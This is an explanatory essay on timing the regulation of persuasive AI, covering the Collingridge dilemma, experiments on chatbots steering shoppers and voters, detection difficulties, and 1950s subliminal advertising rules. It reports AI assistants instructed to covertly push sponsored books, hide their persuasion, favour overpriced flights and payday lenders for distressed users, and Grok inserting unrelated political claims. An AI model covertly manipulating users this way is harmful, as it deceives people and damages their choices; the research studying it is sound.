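# When to regulate AI persuasion before harms are observable

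## What is the timing problem in regulating a new technology?

If governments regulate a new technology early, complying costs little because little yet depends on the technology, but lawmakers have to write the rules without knowing how it will affect people. If they wait, they will know more, but firms and customers may have built a great deal on what the rules would change. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). AI systems that persuade people to buy, believe or do things now raise the same problem, because companies have begun to use them while evidence of harm outside the laboratory is still thin.

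*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a shopping experiment. About 2,000 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked at random as sponsored. Among participants using an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, hardly more than chance. Among those talking to an AI assistant instructed to nudge them towards sponsored titles, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of this group noticed any bias. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and the steered ones kept theirs about as often as everybody else. When the researchers then revealed which titles had sponsors, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who had kept it still did.

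It is hard to identify anyone the experiment harmed, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random and sponsored books were on average no worse than others. A real shop would steer customers toward whichever books it was paid to promote, and a customer might end up with a worse or more expensive book and never see the one they would otherwise have picked. But a regulator investigating that shop would find no complaint, a fairly satisfied customer, and a loss equal to the difference in quality or price between two books. The regulator could act on experimental evidence or wait until someone can show harm.

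### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer to it

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarises Collingridge's argument that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowing about them, whether present or future, and being able to change the technology. The information problem is that people lack this knowledge early on, and the power problem is that they lack the ability to make changes later. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later anyone could see these effects, but changing the car had become slow and expensive.

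Collingridge attributed the power problem to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on how the dilemma has played out in practice, adds a political cause, since groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it. Economists call the result lock-in, when changing a product or a business model costs far more than it would have at the start. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that Collingridge thought made a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He had nuclear power stations and the space shuttle in mind. The book-selling assistant has few of these features. Its steering came from a plain-text instruction that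 a shop could delete in a minute. If AI persuasion does lock in, it will more likely be because firms come to rely on the income.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to escape the dilemma through better forecasting. He adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people will always make mistakes. He also distinguished deciding under risk, where one can list the possible outcomes and estimate their probabilities, from deciding under ignorance, where one doesn't know all the possible outcomes. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build more power stations as a precaution, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows.

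So he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage in the meantime. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open, which economists would discuss as option value. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred the choice with low fixed costs, since less money is wasted if it turns out wrong. This advice differs from the precautionary principle, which concerns how much proof of danger a government needs before it acts.

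On this test the shopping assistant gets a mixed result, because a mistaken decision to let it steer customers would be easy to correct but hard to discover. If most customers never notice the steering and the shop keeps its instructions secret, the mistake could go undetected for years.

### Objections to the dilemma

Croy mainly objects that Collingridge considered only two situations, ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, when most technologies fall somewhere in between. Nobody in 1908 could have predicted the effects of mass motoring, but someone in 1990 could have predicted those of the electric car much better. Collingridge also gave no test for when a technology counts as new, so it is unclear when his advice should apply.

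*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds some technologies harder to regulate than others. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, as when a novel engine emits gases that chemists already understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could not work out every path to a rare disaster, but regulators could demand many layers of backup because a modest number of competent operators ran the systems and nearly everyone agreed on strict control. The article's hard cases are harms that nobody had a theory of until late (as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer), harms that depend heavily on how people react to a technology, and technologies too loosely defined to write a rule about, among which it includes AI.

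The harms of AI persuasion seem predictable in some ways but not in others. People already know what can go wrong when a shop assistant earns commission and steers customers accordingly. But AI persuasion happens in a very large number of private conversations, and its effect depends on how each person responds, which makes it harder to understand and control.

If the two halves of the dilemma come in degrees, a better guide than the calendar is whether a substantial business already depends on the practice in question. Regulation is early before that point and late after it. This test applies to each practice separately, since one product can contain old and new practices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts produced for governments, put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week but described companies as only beginning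 to place sponsored content in AI chats. By then, a rule about chatbots in general would have been late, but a rule about paid steering inside them might still have been early.

Croy also found a gap in Collingridge's remedy. Correctability costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires a forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had given up on making. In 1908, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. Croy instead asks only that at least some of the options developers pursue be easy to correct. The objection to Collingridge looks sound, though it is weaker where the correctable option is cheap. For example, requiring a shop to keep a record of what it told its AI assistant to promote would cost little even if the harm turned out to be trivial.

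The remaining objection, from Genus and Stirling, is that the word "control" suggests a machine with somebody at the levers, while real decisions about technology emerge from struggles between parties with very unequal power. Collingridge recognized some of this, writing that learning by trial and error needs different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. He did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they could get a say against large firms and the experts those firms pay. Genus and Stirling add that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change that call for fast and broad action.

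A persuasive shopping assistant involves the company that trained the model, the shop, the sponsors, the regulators in each country where the shop sells, and customers who may not know they have a stake. If each of them has a veto, the party that profits most from the practice can block efforts to correct it.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues restate the timing problem as an "evidence dilemma". The abilities of AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too soon may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which may become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society stays exposed to whatever risks exist.

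The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma but differs in two ways that matter for policy. Collingridge's concern was that waiting would mean losing the power to change a technology, while in the evidence dilemma waiting exposes people to harm, which could happen even if every AI product were easy to alter. Bengio and colleagues also warn about entrenched bad rules, as well as the entrenched technologies that worried Collingridge.

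The reasons for the regulator's ignorance also differ. Collingridge's regulator does not know the effects because they have not happened yet, and will learn them in time. Bengio and colleagues describe a regulator who may lack evidence that already exists, since developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves. Meanwhile, the systems improve from month to month, so a careful study may describe a product that firms have already replaced. Waiting therefore yields less knowledge than Collingridge supposed, unless someone has the access and legal power to collect it. Bengio and colleagues' mandate was to gather the science, and they recommend no particular policy for resolving the dilemma.

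### Persuasion, manipulation and three kinds of harm

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fitness coach to show that the two often occur together in one conversation. The coach persuades a reluctant client by explaining the proven health benefits of exercise, and manipulates the client by shaming them about their body. A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that converses or acts with the assigned aim of changing a person's beliefs or choices. The assistant in the book experiment was one because the researchers gave it sponsored titles to promote. A general chatbot that happens to change someone's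 mind while answering a question is not a persuasive agent.

Experts disagree about where manipulation begins. El-Sayed and colleagues call AI output manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in a way likely to damage the person's decision-making. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Under Bengio's definition, the book assistant manipulated most of the people it steered. Under El-Sayed's, it depends on what the assistant told them, since an accurate account of why a crime novel suits a reader of crime novels neither exploits a bias nor misrepresents anything. One could reply that hiding the sponsor is itself a misrepresentation, because readers who knew about the sponsor would trust the advice less. Lawmakers have to settle where manipulation begins before writing a rule, and their answer will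 determine how much ordinary selling the rule covers.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. Many philosophers hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when things turn out well for them, because it fails to respect their ability to decide for themselves. Honest persuasion can also end badly. For example, a parent might follow sound advice about a nutritious meal and serve it to a child with an allergy that nobody knew about.

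Arguments about timing often run together three claims about harm:

- Harm is foreseeable when people can expect it from what they already know, before any case has come up. Anyone who has dealt with a commission salesman can foresee that paid steering will sometimes leave customers worse off.
- Harm has occurred when somebody is in fact worse off, whether or not anyone can tell.
- Harm is observable when a regulator can measure it and attribute it to its cause with data that it can obtain.

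Harm can occur long before anyone can observe it. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when chemists worked out in the 1970s that they destroy ozone. In Collingridge's example of the car, harm becomes observable as it grows, because smog over a city is hard to miss. The harm from a persuasive agent could grow without becoming observable. Salvi and colleagues could measure the steering toward sponsored books because they had chosen those books themselves and had a comparison group who used a search page. A regulator would need the shop's logs and something to compare them with. "Wait for evidence of harm" could therefore mean waiting until harm occurs or until someone can prove it, and for AI persuasion that proof might never come.

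### Rules that apply before harm and after it

Some rules apply before anyone has suffered harm. A ban forbids a practice outright. A licence forbids it until the firm has satisfied an authority that it is acceptable, as with new medicines. A design duty lets the firm go ahead but requires some feature in the product, such as backup safety systems in a reactor or a label on a sponsored listing. All three require officials to describe the bad practice in advance, with whatever knowledge they have, and a badly drawn rule also stops useful products. Regulators sometimes try to learn first through a sandbox, in which firms test a product under official supervision. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) note in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* that the EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes, and that authorities can halt a test if serious risks appear.

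Other rules take effect after a harm or breach has occurred. Under liability, the injured person sues and the firm pays compensation, a prospect that is supposed to make firms careful beforehand. In enforcement, a public authority investigates and punishes a breach of a general duty, such as the duty not to mislead consumers. These rules require less foresight because a court or agency judges what actually happened, but they do require observable facts. Liability needs a victim who knows about the injury and can trace it to a defendant. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law handles this well for AI, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The steered book buyer would rarely consult a lawyer. An enforcement agency might do better if it could see the assistant's instructions.

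Whether a rule applies before or after harm is separate from whether it is passed early or late. After the drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, the United States passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which, as Eguiluz and colleagues recount, required rigorous clinical trials of new drugs. This regulation was late, because the pharmaceutical industry was already large and well established, but for every drug since, it has applied before harm. A legislature could also regulate early by passing a liability rule for persuasive AI agents while hardly any firm depends on them, but the rule would help customers only once they could prove a loss.

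## What has AI persuasion been shown to do, and would its harms be noticed?

Most evidence about AI persuasion comes from experiments that compare people who talked with a persuasive system to people who did not. In three large experiments from 2026, an assistant steered most shoppers to sponsored books, AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters could, and a chatbot that worked political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks hardly changed anyone's mind. A regulator looking at a real product would usually have no such comparison.

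### Steering shoppers to sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment had five versions, with about 400 people in each. Two were the search page and the nudging assistant already described. The other three help explain why the assistant steered so many more people. When the assistant listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one, which was not reliably different from the share on the search page. Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference unless the model was told to persuade.

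In another version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books, but 55.5% still chose one. When the researchers told an assistant to persuade people without letting them notice, the share fell to 40.7%, largely because the assistant used its stronger techniques less. That was still almost twice the rate on the search page.

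| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Each person's detection accuracy was the share of their named books that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Detection failed mostly because people didn't suspect bias. Only 14.6% of people using the concealing assistant suspected any, but 68% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

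The label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but groups of 400 can reliably reveal only differences of about 10 points or more. Given the margins of error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a reduction of about 12 points, and even the largest of these would not return people to the behavior seen on the search page. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with 179 people, also gives reason to doubt labels. Nearly half the participants noticed no advertising in a chatbot's answers even when the answers came with a disclosure. Without a disclosure, participants rated the answers containing ads as more credible and helpful than the ad-free ones.

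Salvi and colleagues also classified what the assistant wrote. It praised sponsored books almost without exception, but the best predictor of whether a customer chose one was how it treated the other books. It added caveats to those or described them briefly and flatly. Outright false claims were rare, so searching the transcripts for lies would turn up little. The assistant picked its own techniques, so these are correlations, and some customers may simply have been easier to steer.

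The effect may be smaller in a real shop, because participants did not pay for the book and the researchers asked them not to look up the titles online. Many also seem not to have cared much about the choice. In every group, steered or not, more than 60% of people gave up their book for a dollar, though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The effect could also be larger, because a real advertiser would match products to customers, while the researchers picked the sponsored titles at random. The experiment covered one session and one kind of product, so it cannot show whether customers who return to the same assistant would come to trust it more or less. The five AI models tested, from different companies, did not differ reliably in how well they steered people.

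### Out-arguing champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The study, supported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers nearly 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes talking with a human or an AI system that was trying to raise that rating, and then rated it again. The researchers subtracted the change in ratings among people who had chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

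AI systems raised agreement with a position by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions, 6.9 for professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 4.7 for members of the public paid to act as persuaders. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

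The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The tool did not reliably improve their results. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

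The researchers think AI persuades by supplying more information. The unrestricted systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the opinion change. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up. The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete, because the researchers limited length and speed directly but did not separately control the number of claims.

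The slowed-down AI still persuaded people about as well as a coached champion. A company could run thousands of copies of it at once, so limiting AI to human speed would remove its superiority in a single conversation but not its advantage in scale.

In a separate experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and talking with AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. However, the sums were small, and participants were giving from a bonus they had just received.

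These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, about four and a half months later, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Nobody measured opinions in between, so it is unclear whether most of the effect faded within days or over months. The timing matters for elections because a campaign could hold its conversations in the final week.

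The participants were volunteers in paid online surveys, and they were talking with strangers. A friend, a doctor or a canvasser at the door might do better against AI than a stranger typing online. Changing an opinion also doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this earlier work also found that the information-heavy approach that best changes opinions was less effective at getting people to act.

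### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people a subject and paid them to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how a persuasive chatbot affects people who use it for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it.

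They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, 632 of the 1,738 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated subject.

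The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, covert persuasion would have shifted support by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

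Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject to give persuasion a good chance, since few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to common subjects such as jobs and money. But the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to every version of the assistant. Even with these additions, 40% of the people with the covert version never encountered it.

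Users of the covert version were also slightly more suspicious than others that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that covert persuasion would hurt a company's business. The effect looks small. Use did not fall measurably during the eight weeks, but that is weak evidence because the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

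The experiment may overstate what a real company could do, because opinions on a more contested issue would probably have been harder to shift, and the payments and suggested topics gave the chatbot more openings than ordinary use would. It may also understate the effect, because the researchers told the chatbot to raise the issue briefly and at most once per conversation. They used only written instructions, without training the model to be more persuasive, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material.

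### Why these results are compatible

The effect of a persuasive system on a population depends on how many people discuss the issue with it, how much of the conversation concerns that issue, and how soon afterwards they make a decision. Hackenburg and colleagues had everyone discuss the assigned issue at length and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rarely talked about basic income, the chatbot said little about it when they did, and weeks could pass before the final survey.

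Rare openings explain only part of the weak result. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If a covert mention worked as well as an open conversation, the average effect should have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18, but it was 0.034. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who actually encountered the argument was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One likely reason is that the sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect probably also faded over time. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the topic in the last day before the final survey, though people who talked about money that week may differ from others in ways that affect the result.

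None of these three obstacles applies to shoppers. They start the conversation because they want a recommendation, the conversation is entirely about what to buy, and they may choose within minutes, before any effect can fade. Many will also have no existing opinion about the products, whereas Velez's chatbot argued against a view the person already held. These differences probably explain why similar technology with similar hidden instructions had a large effect in one experiment and almost none in the other.

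That inference goes well beyond the data. Salvi and colleagues told people to shop, so they did not measure how often customers ask a chatbot for advice or how many follow it. No one has run a commercial version of Velez's experiment, with a hidden sales instruction in an assistant that people use for months and pay through. Real customers can also read reviews, compare prices or leave without buying. Books are cheap, and a person choosing a mortgage may be more careful, or may rely on the assistant more because the subject is confusing.

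The other half of the inference, that political persuasion lacks openings, holds mainly for a general assistant trying to bring up a subject the user did not raise. A political campaign can start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. But people may not reply. If one recipient in a hundred had a conversation as effective as Velez's open one, the 21-point shift would average only about 0.2 points across the whole list.

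Voters can also start the conversation. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in which elections or voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations in late September 2026. That share is small, but a single conversation about the election can still matter, even if a person has hundreds of others with a chatbot. According to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), 13% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots to find information relevant to their vote. Those conversations are more like shopping than like Velez's covert mentions, since the voter has asked for help with a choice.

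### What happens outside the laboratory

The best evidence on commercial recommendations in ordinary use is observational. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) matched volunteers' web browsing with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2% searched for it on Google in the seven days after a chatbot recommended it, compared with 2.9% in matching earlier periods. The share who visited the brand's site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and the share who visited its pages at a retailer rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

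These numbers are much smaller than those in the book experiment, partly because nobody had to choose anything. Chatbot recommendations still seem to affect what people look for, since competing brands missing from the same answer gained far less. However, someone already leaning toward a brand might phrase a question in a way that leads the chatbot to recommend it, and Iannelli and Ai cannot rule this out because the study had no random assignment. They did not observe purchases or study paid steering, and both work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how consumers shop with AI.

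*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) offers some evidence on actual spending. In this randomized trial, some of about 4,000 Americans talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected both their planned and actual spending. The assistant had nothing to sell, so the trial shows that people act on advice they ask for, and a sponsor would want to influence that advice.

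In politics, evidence of real-world effects is scarcer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, the campaigns and intelligence agencies that can all use it should have produced visible results by now, and they have not. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks meaningful influence is harder to achieve in practice than experiments suggest. The covert experiment supports both. But an absence of visible results is informative only to the extent that someone could have seen them, and a one-point effect on an election would be very hard to see.

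People do notice crude attempts at persuasion. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press reported it. This suggests that outsiders can catch a chatbot that changes the subject, but it is weak evidence that they would catch one that slants its answers to users' questions.

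Companion chatbots offer users an ongoing friendship or romance with an AI character. They are persuasive agents only if someone gives them an aim, such as keeping a user subscribed, but a person who depends on one emotionally would presumably be easy to influence. The evidence on well-being is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. *CoMPASS* (2026) describes studies that link companion use with loneliness on average and find a subgroup whose emotional dependence deepens. It also describes studies that find chatbots reduce loneliness about as much as human contact does. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an analysis of social media posts in which companion users came to express more distress of several kinds, though they also described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations.

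Most of this work cannot separate cause from effect, because lonely people may seek out AI companions. Randomized trials avoid that problem, and their results are less alarming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with a companion or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. But people assigned a companion for three weeks may differ from people who choose one and use it for years. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, but noted a lack of systematic studies.

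### Persuasion that helps people

AI persuasion can also do good, and a rule restricting it would give up some of those benefits. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of their own open conversation about basic income. Earlier trials of this kind followed people for up to two months, so the effects can outlast the conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them.

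Chatbots that nobody has instructed to persuade can also correct mistaken beliefs. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* found that talking with AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in false information to the same extent as searching the web, which is what many people would otherwise do. But political scientist Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, describes a review in which people who used chatbots sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs about science than people who read information written by experts.

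Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion might help small charities compete with established ones, though it might equally strengthen whoever can pay for the best systems, or the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue. In the donation experiment, the AI did good if people would otherwise have spent the money on something trivial, but it only moved donations between charities if they would otherwise have given the money to another one.

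### Why harm could stay unseen

To say that a persuasive agent harmed someone, a regulator has to know what that person would have done without it. Tappin applies this point to chatbots in general. Talking to one for 15 minutes reduced loneliness compared with watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts, but not compared with talking to a stranger online, so whether the chatbot helps depends on what it replaces. A customer who buys a sponsored book sees only that book and the assistant's description of the others. The shop may not see the alternative either. Iannelli and Ai point out that standard web analytics credit a sale to the customer's last click, such as a Google search, and so miss the chatbot that first suggested the brand.

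Victims report many other kinds of commercial harm, but most of the people steered in the book experiment noticed no bias, so they would have had nothing to report. Customer satisfaction ratings would not reveal the problem either, because people who used any version of the chat, including the steering version, rated the experience more highly than people who used the search page.

Even when a regulator knows where to look, small effects require very large samples. Suppose that covert persuasion raises support for a ballot measure from 50% to 51%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

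n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people per group and 78,400 in all.

Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison, about a thirtieth of that total. They adjusted for each person's earlier answers to improve precision, but their estimate of a one-point effect still had a standard error of 1.36 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7. An experiment with that precision would reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more, and would miss a real one-point effect roughly eight times out of nine.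 Reliably detecting a one-point effect would take some 37,000 people, about 14 times as many. The detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from combining three questions about basic income, which gives a more sensitive measure than a single vote, and even that result was at the edge of statistical significance.

This was also a randomized experiment, run over months by researchers who controlled the chatbot. If a company changed its assistant for everyone at once, there would be no comparison group. Yet a one-percentage-point shift among ten million users would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. The companion trial had 183 participants. If they were split evenly, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so its finding of no overall effect does not rule out modest harm.

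The difference in the book experiment, 22.4% versus 61.2%, is so large that it would show up with only 22 people in each group. A regulator could therefore detect steering on that scale in a shop with a small sample, but would have difficulty getting the shop's records.

Velez and colleagues are more optimistic about outside detection. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions over time and look for changes. This would probably work for a chatbot that promoted one product or party to everybody. It would be harder if the chatbot adapted to each user, as theirs did by arguing for basic income to opponents and against it to supporters. An auditor who averaged the answers might find no lean, only that the topic came up unusually often. Auditors could imitate different kinds of users, but they would have to guess which characteristics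 the system responds to.

Access to real conversations would help detect harms, but there are good reasons not to publish them. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, because the rest often contain personal information and because someone could use conversations labelled by how persuasive they were to train more persuasive models. Iannelli and Ai withheld the size of their panel as commercially sensitive. A regulator with legal powers could obtain such records without publishing them, but would first need a reason to request them.

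Some harm would be visible, since commercial steering is easier to prove when the sponsored product is clearly worse. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier experiment, testing 12 models without human participants. The models were given a travel assistant's instructions that mentioned sponsoring airlines, and a choice between a sponsored flight at $1,200 or more and a comparable one at $700 or less. The ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When told to promote payday lenders, which offer short, expensive loans, and asked for help by a user in financial distress, the open models mentioned the lenders in 96% of trials and the OpenAI models did so in every trial.

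Nobody knows how many real people would have accepted this advice, and the two OpenAI models were old. But a borrower who took the loan would have a contract, an interest rate and a debt, which a court or agency could compare with the alternatives. Asking for a neutral comparison table first reduced sponsored flight recommendations to 1% for the open models and zero for the others, but this protects only travelers who already suspect bias.

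At the other end of the range, some losses are not financial. If a sponsored novel is as good as the one a reader would otherwise have chosen, the reader loses only some control over the choice. A regulator that counts manipulation itself as a harm may still want a rule, but will have no figure to put on the damage. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI companions, which could encourage dependence and limit independent decisions while the user remains content.

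Salvi's experiment offers one way to measure this kind of loss, by telling people about the steering and seeing who changes their mind. Once told, the share keeping their book fell by five points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among participants who had seen the warning and the labels throughout, which suggests that the warning and labels had not told them what they wanted to know. Among users of the search page, the fall was only 1.2 points. A real shop would have no reason to run this test on its customers, and they could not run it themselves.

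## What happened when regulators acted early?

The harm from persuasive AI could stay hidden for years, so governments may have to act on incomplete evidence to prevent it. They have done this before, sometimes on evidence that turned out to be wrong. Subliminal advertising, recombinant DNA, genetic discrimination and the first powered vehicles on British roads all prompted early rules. For each, it helps to ask what people knew at the time, who already depended on the practice, what drawbacks the rule had, and whether anyone later revised it.

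### Subliminal advertising

On September 12, 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary told a press conference that he could advertise to people without their noticing. As Messaris (2013) recounts in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, Vicary claimed to have flashed messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola onto the screen of a New Jersey cinema for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds. Over six weeks, he said, popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

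Vicary, who was selling the technique, produced few records of his test, so regulators knew little beyond his claims. Within weeks, members of Congress demanded action. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, hesitated. Its chairman did not know whether the agency should do anything even if it caught stations using the technique, according to the trade magazine *Sponsor* (1957). The FCC issued a notice advising caution. Broadcasters moved faster, partly to protect their reputation. Elliston reports in *The Subliminal Scares* that their national association asked its 300 member stations in November 1957 not to use the technique while it studied the matter. In June 1958 the association and the networks banned the technique.

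In November 1958 the British minister responsible for broadcasting told Parliament that subliminal advertising would already break the Television Act, which had been passed three years before Vicary's announcement (Hansard, 1958). The question arose because a Welsh broadcaster had flashed the words "keep watching" on screen, though the company insisted that viewers could plainly see the message. In private the government was less sure. In a letter reproduced in The National Archives' *Subliminal advertising* (1958), another minister suggested consulting government lawyers, partly because the Act's clause on advertising did not clearly cover a message that sold nothing. The ban also did not cover every medium. When an MP asked for one that did, a third minister replied that this was not really his department's job, according to a separate entry in Hansard (1958).

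Almost nobody depended on subliminal advertising. Time reported in 1957 that all three American networks denied having used it. The advertising business that Vicary hoped to build failed. Messaris's best guess is that subliminal advertising persuaded nobody to buy anything in the following five decades, partly because ordinary film and television cannot show an image briefly enough to escape notice.

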